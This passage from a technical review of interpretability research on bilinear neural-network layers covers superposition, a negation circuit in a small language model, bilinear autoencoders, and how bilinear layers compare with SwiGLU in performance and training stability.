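| 0, 0 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.026 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1.16, 0.16 | 0.186 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.16, 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.32 | 1 |

A single ReLU does slightly better than the product when both features are off or both are on, but worse when only one is on, because it adds the two errors. A pair of ReLUs whose difference is flat on both sides of a threshold gives exactly the right output in all three cases, as long as the two errors add up to less than ⅓.

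Sparsity helps the bilinear layer here because, with five of 10,000 features on, both features are off in 99.9% of pairs, so almost all the products have less noise than the values they came from. Errors on active features, however, build up across layers. In the worst case, an AND of eight features, computed by three layers of pairwise products, comes out as 1.16⁸ ≈ 3.3 instead of 1. That ignores the new interference in each layer, which also grows. Five active features produce ten ANDs and five copies of single features, so a second layer that multiplied all of these would have 15 active inputs, and the formula ℓ/√d gives an error of 0.47 for 1,000 neurons. A network therefore can't keep computing every pair and must pass on only selected ANDs.

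Hänni and colleagues have the same problem with ReLUs, where the error can grow exponentially with depth. They solve it by placing an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. This layer writes each active feature as +1 or −1 on a random set of neurons, then rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding uses a staircase function built from eight ReLUs and removes any error below ⅓. It fails on a neuron where the active features sum to more than 2 or less than −2, which is rare when few features are active. With these layers, a network of width d can emulate logical circuits about d^1.5 wide, at any depth up to a polynomial in the circuit's width. Hänni and colleagues also cite a finding that small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely affect its output, as weak evidence that real models correct errors too.

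Bilinear layers can only approximate such flat steps, for example with 3x² − 2x³, which has zero slope at 0 and 1. Two bilinear layers with biases can compute this function if the first squares x and the second multiplies the result by 3 − 2x, taking x from the residual stream. The function turns 0.16 into 0.07 and 1.16 into 0.92, and applying it again gives 0.01 and 0.98. So bilinear networks can reduce noise in on/off features, but this takes extra layers. It works this well only if each feature has its own neurons. When features outnumber neurons, the squares also interfere with one another.

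### Frequencies mixed without need

The small bilinear network trained on modular addition, mentioned in the previous section, also mixed its features, but for a different reason. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as with hours on a clock. Like other networks trained on this task, the model represented each number as an angle at certain frequencies and added the angles. This requires products, as in cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which a bilinear layer can compute exactly.

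The model used two frequencies and had enough room to represent them separately, but each of the four columns of its embedding matrix contained both. The weights of its bilinear layer were all close to 1 or −1, and rounding them to those values lowered the loss. The model's author then multiplied the embedding by a matrix that separated the frequencies and changed the bilinear weights to compensate. The network still computed the same function, but many of the bilinear weights were now zero and the layer was much easier to read.

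The author argues that training favors mixing because it makes the outputs larger. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as a correct model becomes more confident, so larger outputs reduce it. Suppose one layer mixes two features by computing their sum and difference, and the next layer does the same again. Every weight is 1 or −1, and the result is twice the original features. Two layers that pass each feature through separately with a weight of 1 leave the features the same size. So if training limits the size of individual weights, mixing gives a stronger signal. The author also expected ordinary weight decay to favor mixing, but this is doubtful because weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and separate features with weights of √2 give the same doubling for the same penalty.

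This resembles the case of two orthogonal features that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. It is not superposition in the usual sense, because the features don't outnumber the dimensions. Such mixing would make individual weights confusing to read, but if the mixing is a rotation, it only rotates the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

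Researchers have disagreed about whether a well-known toy ReLU model computes in superposition. Braun and colleagues introduced this "compressed computation" model in 2025 to test methods for splitting up a network's parameters. It has 100 sparse inputs and 50 ReLU neurons, and has to compute the ReLU of every input. A simple solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the others. The trained model had a lower loss than this solution and seemed to treat all 100 inputs alike, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

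*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation. The model placed its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions in a residual stream, so each target contained small amounts of the other inputs. The network therefore had to reproduce this unintended mixture as well as compute the ReLUs. Its advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without the mixing.

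Removing the mixture was not enough to get real computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) confirmed that the clean model, trained on squared error, learns half of the functions and ignores the rest. (Heimersheim also co-wrote the earlier critique.) When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 functions about equally well.

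The exponent determines whether spreading errors out reduces the loss. One error of 1 and four errors of ½ have the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and ¼ respectively. Minimizing squared error therefore favors neither, much as Linda and Phil found for storage, while minimizing the fourth power strongly favors many small errors. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave the evenly spread solution.

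They also found that each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and that each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The sets overlap little, so the output layer can identify the active input from the neurons that respond. To test this, they moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, and the strongest output was always the second input's. Compared with the trained network, the loss was 1.12 times as high for a network with randomly designed sets and only three adjustable numbers, and about 26 times as high for the best solution without superposition. These ratios use the fourth-power loss, which the trained network was optimized for, so they overstate its advantage on squared error.

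The sets of neurons resemble the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues designed by hand. A separate paper, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), accepts that the new network computes in superposition. Training can therefore produce such solutions in ReLU layers, but whether it does depends on the loss. None of these studies trained a bilinear layer on a comparable task, such as computing 100 products with 50 neurons.

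### Interference as a table of pairs

Bilinear layers can plainly compute in superposition too, and their interference is no smaller in principle. The difference is in how one can describe it. In a ReLU layer, the error that one active feature causes in a reading depends on what else is active. In a bilinear layer, an active pair (t, u) always adds the same amount to the reading for (r, s):

(f_rs · f_tu) / |f_rs|².

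One can therefore list every possible source of error for an AND without running the network, though not how often each one occurs.

The list of errors is the interaction matrix for the output direction f_rs, written in terms of features. An eigendecomposition of this matrix would probably not reveal the AND. With 10,000 orthogonal features and 1,000 random neurons, the entry for the intended pair is ½ and the other entries are typically around 0.016, but there are so many of them that the intended pair accounts for only about one part in 50,000 of the sum of squared entries. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues would mostly describe interference between features that almost never occur together. Trained weights should be less noisy than random ones, but the example shows why the MNIST method may not carry over to layers with many superposed features. Someone who already knows the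 directions of r and s can look up their entry directly.

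## A negation circuit in a small language model

For language models, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the feature directions, then read from the bilinear weights how pairs of those features interact. Their main model is a transformer with six layers and about 33 million parameters. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories in simple English, after removing corrupted text and the exact duplicates that made up about 20% of the stories. The model follows the Llama design but replaces the SwiGLU layers with bilinear ones. Its vectors have 512 entries, each bilinear layer has 2,048 neurons, and the vocabulary has 4,096 lower-case tokens. For a wider test, they also trained two models on web pages from the FineWeb dataset, one with 12 layers (162 million parameters) and one with 16 layers (335 million).

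They trained one set of SAEs on the inputs to the MLP layers and another on the outputs. In the TinyStories model, each SAE has 2,048 features, four times the number of dimensions in its input. At each token, it keeps the 30 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, a rule called TopK.

### The tensor in terms of features

An SAE gets each feature's strength from a dot product with its encoder direction, and rebuilds the vector from the features' decoder directions. Sharkey's pairwise sum therefore applies approximately, with a_r as the strength of input feature r and d_r as its decoder direction. To study one output feature, we take its encoder direction e as the output direction and compute the interaction matrix Q as for the image classifiers. The output feature's strength, before the TopK rule, is then

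e·P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) ≈ Σ_r Σ_s a_r a_s (d_rᵀQd_s).

The number d_rᵀQd_s measures how strongly input features r and s jointly drive the output feature. It depends on the weights and the feature directions, but not on the text. For example, if it is 0.1 and the two features have strengths 2 and 3, the pair contributes 0.6 in each order, or 1.2 in total. Repeating this for all the output features rewrites the whole bilinear tensor in terms of SAE features:

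G_prs = Σ_o Σ_j Σ_k e_po S_ojk d_rj d_sk,

where e_po is entry o of the encoder direction of output feature p, and S is the symmetrized tensor.

The rewritten tensor has 4.3 billion distinct entries, about 2.1 million for each of the 2,048 output features, compared with 67 million in the original tensor S. But each entry now relates three features that people may be able to name, and when 30 input features are active at a token, only 465 entries per output feature matter.

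The formula is approximate only because the SAE doesn't reconstruct its input exactly. As with Sharkey's path expansion, dividing x by its size before the layer doesn't change the terms' relative sizes.

### Predicting a good word after "not"

The circuit that Pearce and colleagues describe computes two output features in layer 4. Both are active on negation words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for negative words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The authors call them the not-good and not-bad features, after the phrases they help to complete.

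The not-good feature is useful when something in a story is going wrong. In one of the passages that activate it most, Lily's mother tells her to stay away from a ladder because it is "not safe". The danger makes negative words likely in general, but after "not", it takes a positive word to keep the meaning negative. The not-bad feature is useful in the opposite case, as when a mother explains that a friendly bee would not hurt her child.

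The largest entries for the not-good feature show how the layer computes it. One group of input features promotes negative words (the paper's appendix lists features for dangerous actions, worry and bad endings), and another is active on negation words. Features from the two groups interact strongly and positively with each other but hardly at all with themselves, so the not-good feature needs both, like an AND gate. A positive-sentiment feature has interactions of the opposite sign, so together with a negation word it lowers the not-good feature. These strong interactions are all far larger in magnitude than typical interactions between different features, which have a standard deviation of 0.004.

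The paper describes the blue squares in its plot of these features first as negative sentiment and then as positive. Negative must be correct, because there are several blue squares, while the plot's only positive-sentiment feature has a different marker, and most of the features in the appendix concern bad events.

Two eigenvalues of the interaction matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A pair of nearly equal size and opposite sign is what a product of two quantities gives, as with x₁x₂. To see how this works here, let n be the amount of negation and s the amount of negative sentiment, with s = −1 for positive sentiment. If these two directions are at right angles and each lies halfway between the two eigenvectors, the two terms add up to

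0.62 (n + s)²/2 − 0.66 (n − s)²/2.

| Situation | n | s | Positive term | Negative term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negative sentiment only | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negation and negative sentiment | 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Negation and positive sentiment | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

As with the AND, the terms cancel when only one quantity is present. But sentiment can be negative or positive. A negation with positive sentiment activates only the negative eigenvector, which makes the sum strongly negative.

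That negative value is also useful, because the decoder directions of the not-good and not-bad features are almost exactly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. A large negative value for one should therefore go with a large positive value for the other. The layer needs only one product, negation times sentiment, whose sign determines which kind of word to predict. The SAE uses two features because its feature strengths are never negative. This resembles the earlier "French verb" and "German verb" example, though one such pair does not show that bilinear layers tend to use this arrangement.

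Pearce and colleagues also checked the two eigenvectors against directions that don't come from an SAE. When they projected these directions onto the eigenvectors, the difference between the model's output directions for "bad" and "good" fell among the sentiment features, and the layer's input for "not" at the start of a text fell among the negation features.

The two eigenvectors leave much of the feature unexplained. Their sum has a correlation of 0.66 with the not-good feature's strength, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active, so a linear fit would explain 44% or 58% of the variance, respectively. We can roughly estimate how dominant the two eigenvalues are by assuming that the input features cover the 512 dimensions evenly. Random entries of the typical interaction size, 0.004, would then give eigenvalues of at most about 0.18, so 0.62 and −0.66 clearly stand out. But their squares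 make up only about a fifth of the sum of squares over all 512 eigenvalues.

The authors say they cherry-picked this circuit. They don't report removing the two eigenvectors to test whether the model stops predicting words like "safe" after "not". The adversarial masks provided that kind of causal evidence for the image classifiers. The explanation covers only one layer, so it doesn't show how earlier layers compute the negation and sentiment features.

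### How few eigenvectors other features need

To find out whether other features are as simple, Pearce and colleagues took one layer about two thirds of the way through each of the three models and approximated its output features using only the top eigenvectors of each feature's interaction matrix. They then measured the correlation between each approximation and the feature's actual strength, counting only inputs where the feature was active because weak values on other inputs are mostly noise.

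The average correlation was about 0.65 with a single eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75 (69% of them, according to an earlier version of the paper). For nine randomly chosen features of the largest model, the correlations using two eigenvectors ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, and seven were above 0.75.

The negation circuit stands out because people can say what it does, not because its approximation, at 0.76, is unusually good. A product of two linear functions needs exactly two eigenvectors, so many output features may be close to a single product. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how often the top two eigenvalues have opposite signs, as they would for a product of two different quantities.

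The test has two weaknesses. Correlation does not depend on scale, so an approximation that is always half the true value would score 1. The test also lacks a comparison with random output directions, so it is hard to tell how much of the low rank is specific to SAE features and how much is a general property of trained bilinear layers.

### Training the autoencoder for longer

The approximation depends heavily on how long the SAE has trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the MLP output at layer 12 of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. They used two eigenvectors to approximate each feature that was active at least 10 times in 100,000 samples.

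| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The loss recovered is the share of the layer's effect on the model's loss that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output. Loss recovered and reconstruction error each improved by about 10%, while the mean correlation more than tripled. Someone choosing an SAE by the usual measures would therefore see little reason to prefer the last one to the first, even though two eigenvectors are almost useless for the first SAE's features.

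One explanation is that undertrained features mix several of the directions the layer uses. Suppose two output directions each depend on a single product, so each has an interaction matrix with two nonzero eigenvalues. The matrix for a direction halfway between them is a mixture of both and generally has four. As training separates the directions, the features would need fewer eigenvectors, even if the mixed directions had reconstructed the activations nearly as well. SAE training uses only activations, not the layer's weights, so if it finds directions that are simple in the weights, that would be independent evidence that the features are real parts of the computation.

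The distribution of the correlations fits this explanation. In the undertrained SAEs, the features split into a group with low correlations and a group with high ones, and the split disappeared with more training. The paper suggests this may indicate a hidden transition near convergence. How often a feature was active had little to do with how well the eigenvectors approximated it, so the rarity of some features does not explain the low correlations.

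Alternatively, longer training may change which inputs activate a feature. The test includes only those inputs, so the correlation could rise without the direction becoming much simpler. Comparing all five SAEs on the same inputs would help separate the two explanations.

The mean was still rising at the end, by 0.07 in the last doubling, so 0.59 is not a final value. It is also below the average of about 0.65 that the main test reached with only one eigenvector. Dictionary size may matter as well, since these five SAEs had 16 features per dimension and, according to the paper, those in the main language experiments had four. Even the last SAE lost a third of the layer's effect on the loss, so explaining all its features would still leave out much of what the layer does.

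### What comes from weights and what from data

The analysis of the negation circuit is only partly weight-based, because its features come from activations on a dataset. The output SAE determines which direction to decompose, so a different one could lead to different circuits. The input SAE only helps people interpret the result, so replacing it would change only the labels and leave the eigenvalues at 0.62 and −0.66.

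Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a limitation, but argue that alternatives such as transcoders and gradient-based approximations depend on data for the computation as well as the features. These alternatives may fail on unfamiliar text, while an interaction matrix is exact for any input.

They also suggest that one could prove limits on a layer's behavior by measuring the weights that a circuit leaves out. For a circuit with two eigenvectors, the omitted terms have a total magnitude of at most |λ₃| |x|², where λ₃ is the remaining eigenvalue of largest magnitude. This bound holds for every input, which no test on a dataset can establish. But it has to allow for an input that lies entirely along the third eigenvector. Real inputs spread over hundreds of dimensions, so the bound would usually be much too loose to be useful.

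A one-layer model can be analyzed without an SAE, because each token in the vocabulary has its own output direction. *Weight-based Decomposition* used these directions to study a TinyStories model with one attention layer, one bilinear layer and no normalization. It looked for patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. When the predicted token was an opening quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one attention head combined a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" with a comma or colon.

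They also computed eigenvectors for the output "swim". At first these mostly captured grammar that applies to any verb, so the authors subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs. One positive eigenvector then responded to aquatic animals as the subject, and one negative eigenvector to water that people don't usually swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The strongest negative eigenvector responded to words related to swimming and lowered the score for "swim". The authors suggest that it cancels cruder predictions from the attention layer, so that the MLP can replace them with better ones.

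The top positive eigenvector combined two patterns: phrases such as "love to", which can precede any verb, and phrases about putting on clothes, which can precede "swimsuit". So an eigenvector found without an SAE can still be polysemantic. The last step also used data, because each eigenvector was interpreted using the texts that activated it most.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Pearce and colleagues propose applying dictionary learning, the kind of method SAEs use, to the bilinear tensor. This would express the interaction matrices of many outputs as sparse sums of shared, simple parts. The parts would be computed from the weights alone and, unlike the eigenvectors, would not have to be orthogonal.

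Nobody appears to have published such a decomposition for a language model. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (August 2026) counts only three substantive works on interpretability, including the paper by Pearce and colleagues. CompInterp's researchers announced on their website in 2025 that they were extending weight-based methods to transformers, but gave no results.

The closest follow-up is the bilinear autoencoder, which uses similar mathematics but decomposes activations instead of an MLP layer's weights. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) applied it to a language model. Each of the autoencoder's hidden units, or latents, is a product f_i = (w_i·x)(v_i·x), like a bilinear neuron, where x is the activation vector. The autoencoder reconstructs all the products x_j x_k, whereas an ordinary SAE reconstructs x itself.

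For a vector with 1,024 entries, that is over a million products, but training never has to compute them individually. The decoder reuses the encoder's weights, so the squared error works out to

Σ_i Σ_l f_i f_l (w_i·w_l)(v_i·v_l) − 2 Σ_i f_i² + |x|⁴,

which needs only the latents and dot products of weight vectors. Training 16,384 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B took about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. The latents have no threshold that sets small values to zero. Instead, a penalty rewards latents whose activity is concentrated on a small share of the tokens, and because it ignores scale, training cannot satisfy it just by shrinking every latent.

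Dooms and Gauderis combined latents that tend to work together, used eigenvectors to find the three most important dimensions of each combination, and plotted activations in that space. The first digits of years formed a circle, different uses of "new" formed a triangle, and verb negation lay along a line. They chose these examples from about 50 candidates, roughly half of which had structure beyond single directions.

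In the later paper, Dooms and colleagues compared three kinds of latent on a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters: single squares, sparse combinations of shared squares, and unrestricted quadratic functions. Reconstruction error was highest for the single squares and lowest for the unrestricted functions. Most of the sparse combinations could each be captured well with five dimensions, whereas the unrestricted latents usually involved far more. The sparse combinations resemble the shared parts that dictionary learning on a bilinear tensor would look for, but they describe the model's activations, and finding them required text.

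In principle, these autoencoders could make a bilinear layer easier to read. The layer's output along any direction is a weighted sum of the products x_j x_k, which are exactly what the autoencoder reconstructs. So for an output direction with interaction matrix Q,

xᵀQx ≈ Σ_i f_i (w_iᵀQv_i).

Each output feature would then have one weight per latent instead of one per pair of features. With 16,384 latents, each feature would have 16,384 weights, compared with 2.1 million in the table for the negation feature. Neither paper does this, and both study Qwen models, whose MLP layers use SwiGLU.

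The negation circuit also shows a possible drawback of a single square, which ignores sign and so can't distinguish not-good from not-bad. Dooms and colleagues present this as an advantage when opposite directions represent one concept, since an ordinary SAE would need two features. In the negation circuit, though, the sign determines whether the model predicts "safe" or "hurt". Products of two different directions and combinations of squares can keep such distinctions if some other part of the activation has a consistent sign. For example, one latent in the Qwen 3.5 model distinguishes "in" before a time from "in" before a place by taking opposite signs.

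Bilinear autoencoders do not determine which features are correct either. When Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%, while the spaces they covered agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity. They conclude that finding the true decomposition may matter less than finding the one that is easiest to interpret at a similar reconstruction error. Both papers leave it to future work to test whether changing a latent changes the model's behavior as expected.

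## What bilinear layers cost in language-model performance

Whether developers would train models with bilinear layers depends largely on how much performance they would lose. Several researchers have trained language models with bilinear and SwiGLU layers under otherwise similar conditions and found small performance gaps. Because the gaps are small, details such as whether the models had equal data or equal training time can change the result.

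### The 2020 comparison

Shazeer's paper introducing SwiGLU is the oldest of these comparisons and the one later work usually cites. Shazeer trained transformers with 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers to fill in missing stretches of web text. The gated and bilinear layers were narrower to make up for their third matrix, so all the models had the same size and needed about the same computation.

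Shazeer trained each model once in full, on about 34 billion input tokens, and also did four shorter runs of each to see how much the results vary by chance. The table gives the log-perplexity on held-out text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. GEGLU is the gated layer that uses GELU.

| Layer | Short runs (spread) | Full run |
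|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 |
| GLU | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer did better than every layer without a gate, and better than the original GLU. It was 0.012 behind SwiGLU, which means it gave the correct token a probability about 1.2% lower on average. SwiGLU improved on ReLU by 0.041 and the bilinear layer improved on it by 0.029, so about 70% of the gain remained without the swish. Swish without a second matrix gave no gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from the multiplication.

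The gap between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU is similar in size to the spread between runs, but it is probably real, because the bilinear layer was also behind by an average of 0.016 in the short runs.

Shazeer then fine-tuned each model once on language-understanding tasks, and the results were noisier. On the GLUE benchmark, the bilinear model scored 83.79, the ReLU model 83.80, and the SwiGLU model 84.36. On SQuAD, which tests question answering about a passage, the bilinear model had the highest share of exactly correct answers of all eight models, at 83.82%, compared with 83.42% for the SwiGLU model. That 0.40-point gap is slightly larger than the spread of about 0.34 points that earlier work had measured between runs.

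### A retest of many transformer changes

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer and found that most did not help. Gated layers were among the exceptions. The study tested a bilinear layer under the name LiGLU, short for linear GLU. All the models below have 223 million parameters.

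| Layer | Final loss | SuperGLUE score | Translation score (BLEU) | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 | 3.50 |
| ReGLU | 1.803 | 76.17 | 27.02 | 3.57 |
| Bilinear | 1.798 | 75.34 | 26.53 | 3.59 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 | 27.02 | 3.53 |

The bilinear layer was 0.009 behind SwiGLU this time and kept about 80% of its gain over ReLU. It also did slightly better than ReGLU, reversing Shazeer's order, so those two are best treated as tied. However, when Narang and colleagues trained these models from scratch to translate English into German, ReGLU and SwiGLU beat ReLU but the bilinear layer did not.

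This check is only partly independent, because Shazeer co-authored the study and it used the code library where he had developed the gated layers. Narang and colleagues suspect that many improvements do not carry over from one codebase to another.

### Equal data or equal time

Pearce and colleagues ran their own comparison with different code, using six-layer models with about 30 million parameters trained on TinyStories. Bilinear, ReGLU and SwiGLU layers each have three matrices, so the models were the same size without any adjustment.

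| Final loss | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When both models trained on the same amount of data, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. The difference nearly disappeared when they trained for the same amount of time, because the bilinear model processed its data faster. These results imply that a SwiGLU training step took roughly 6% longer.

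That speed advantage may shrink with better-optimized code. At width 512, each neuron needs about 1,500 multiplications for its three weight vectors, and the swish adds only a handful of operations. SwiGLU's extra time therefore probably comes from moving data in and out of the graphics card's memory. A fused kernel, which does several operations in one pass, can avoid much of this movement, and Pearce and colleagues note that using one might change the result. In the retest by Narang and colleagues, the bilinear model was less than 2% faster than SwiGLU. A developer with well-optimized code should therefore expect most of the 6% disadvantage to remain.

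Pearce and colleagues write that the result held at every size they tried, but they don't list the sizes or give the spread between runs. They also trained larger bilinear models, with up to 335 million parameters, on about 32 billion tokens, but without a SwiGLU model for comparison. These models show that bilinear layers can be trained at that size, but not how their performance compares with that of SwiGLU layers.

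### Half a billion parameters

The largest direct comparison of layers trained from scratch appears to be in Logan Riggs's *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026). Riggs trained four models with about 500 million parameters on web text. Each used either bilinear or SwiGLU layers, and either standard attention or bilinear attention, which replaces the softmax with a product of two attention patterns. Riggs compared how much data each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

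Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed "basically the same". The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data because its attention was also changed, though people sometimes attribute the increase to the bilinear layers alone.

Even for that larger change, the 4% figure is uncertain. The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters, which may have helped them. Standard attention also ran much faster because it had an optimized kernel, but Riggs assumed that all the models took equally long per step, so the 4% is measured in batches of data rather than computing time.

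In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs thinks this is more likely because the training code had been tuned closely for a model of that size with standard attention than because bilinear variants improve with scale. After weighing these problems, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention performs between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention, a range based on personal judgment rather than statistics.

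The bilinear layer alone had a measured performance penalty of about 6% at 30 million parameters and close to zero at 500 million. The two experiments used different data, code and stopping points, so they don't establish that the penalty shrinks as models grow.

### Why multiplication helps

Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated layers, attributing it to "divine benevolence". Two papers from 2026 try to explain it, and one applies better to a bilinear layer than the other.

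Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, argue that gating makes training faster. Each training example has a gradient, which measures how the model's output on that example changes with each weight. If two examples have similar gradients, changing the weights to correct one also changes the output for the other, so fitting both takes many steps. The neural tangent kernel is the matrix of dot products between every pair of these gradients. Its condition number is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, and in the worst case the number of training steps grows in proportion to this ratio.

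For a very wide two-layer network, Lyu and colleagues show that adding a gate roughly multiplies each entry of this table by the dot product of the two inputs, up to a constant. The cosines of the angles therefore multiply too. For example, if two inputs are 60 degrees apart and their gradients without a gate are also 60 degrees apart, the cosine between their gradients with a gate is ½ × ½ = ¼, an angle of about 76 degrees. Because the angle is wider, the examples interfere less with each other during training. For random inputs of dimension d, the condition number of a ReGLU network is smaller than that of a ReLU network by a factor proportional to d.

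Putting gated layers into GPT-2 and an image model also lowered the measured condition numbers. In small networks, the ungated version often learned faster at first, but the gated one overtook it later. Gated and ungated models with the same training loss had similar gaps between training and test loss, so the advantage of gating seems to be faster learning rather than better generalization.

Lyu and colleagues did not test bilinear layers, but their general formula allows any activation function. With no activation function, the entry for inputs x and x′ is exactly proportional to (x·x′)², compared with x·x′ for a purely linear network, so the multiplication has the same effect here as with a ReLU. The table gives rough condition numbers, calculated from the paper's approximations, for a very wide network with 100 random inputs.

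| Training examples | ReLU | ReGLU | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 20 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 17,500 | 280 | Infinite |

With 1,000 examples, the bilinear layer gets nearly the full benefit. With 10,000, its smallest eigenvalue is zero, because 100 inputs have only 5,050 distinct pairwise products and no weighting of them can fit 10,000 arbitrary answers. The explanation therefore covers only how fast a bilinear layer learns the quadratic functions it can represent. A ReGLU layer can also represent functions that are not quadratic, which might account for SwiGLU's remaining lead. The two-layer result is only suggestive, though, because a transformer can build more complicated functions by stacking many layers.

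*Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) gives the other explanation, which concerns what a layer can represent. A ReLU network with one input approximates a curve with straight segments, while a ReGLU network uses pieces of parabolas, which fit smooth curves better. In theory, doubling the number of neurons cuts the error to a quarter for ReLU and to an eighth for ReGLU. Queiruga's experiments on a smooth function of one variable came close to these rates. ReGLU's advantage was smaller with more inputs, and it had no advantage on a dataset of California house prices.

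This argument does not work for a bilinear layer, which lacks the ReLU that divides the curve into pieces. With one input, a bilinear layer with biases computes a single parabola, however many neurons it has. Queiruga also cautions that the effect may not matter much in large models. Bilinear language models kept 70% to 80% of SwiGLU's gain over ReLU, so faster learning looks like the better explanation for most of that gain.

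### Large values and unstable training

A drawback of bilinear neurons is that their output grows with the square of the input, so it can become very large. If the two factors a neuron multiplies are both 20, its output is 400. SwiGLU grows in the same way when its gate is positive, and developers of large models have had trouble with this.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *PowLU* that SwiGLU's rapid growth produces outliers, which are especially harmful when training uses 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. The more precise of the two common 8-bit formats cannot represent anything above 448. Training systems rescale values to fit, but when a few values are huge, rescaling can push many small ones toward zero. In a comparison at Ant Group, a SwiGLU model trained smoothly with 16-bit numbers, while an 8-bit version had sudden jumps in its loss after about 76,000 steps. Capping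 large values delayed the jumps but did not prevent them.

Jiang and colleagues replaced the swish in SwiGLU with a function that makes the neuron's output grow almost linearly for large inputs. They tested it in models with up to 124 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens, and the benchmark scores were competitive with SwiGLU's.

Two other papers suggest that the problem extends beyond 8-bit training and the swish. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025), SwiGLU models diverged much more often than GELU models in low precision, and SwiGLU also made high-precision training less stable. Removing the normalization before the SwiGLU layer improved stability, so the layer is not the only cause. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that gated layers in general amplify outliers.

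A bilinear layer could be worse in this respect because its neurons can produce large values whether the gate's input is positive or negative, whereas SwiGLU produces them only when it is positive. If the two signs are equally common, a bilinear layer produces large values about twice as often. Nobody appears to have measured whether this makes training less stable.

Some of the usual remedies would also defeat the purpose of using a bilinear layer, because its output would no longer be an exact sum of pairwise products. These include capping the values and using a gate that flattens out, like the one Abohwo and Mosen proposed. Multiplying each neuron by a constant would preserve the exact form, and it might work for bilinear layers, since a scaled version of SwiGLU has already stabilized 8-bit runs that had diverged.

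Some problems appear only late in training. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) cites Fishman and colleagues' finding that correlations within SwiGLU layers begin to rise only after 200 billion tokens. If a bilinear neuron's two weight vectors became parallel, its output would be a square, which always has the same sign and is large whenever either factor is. The longest bilinear runs with a published token count used about 34 billion tokens, so they would have ended long before such a problem appeared.

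### Missing tests at scale

No published study has measured a scaling law for bilinear layers, meaning how their loss falls as models and datasets grow. The largest bilinear language model has 1.1 billion parameters, but Pearce and colleagues made it by fine-tuning a SwiGLU model, so it doesn't show how well one trained from scratch would perform.

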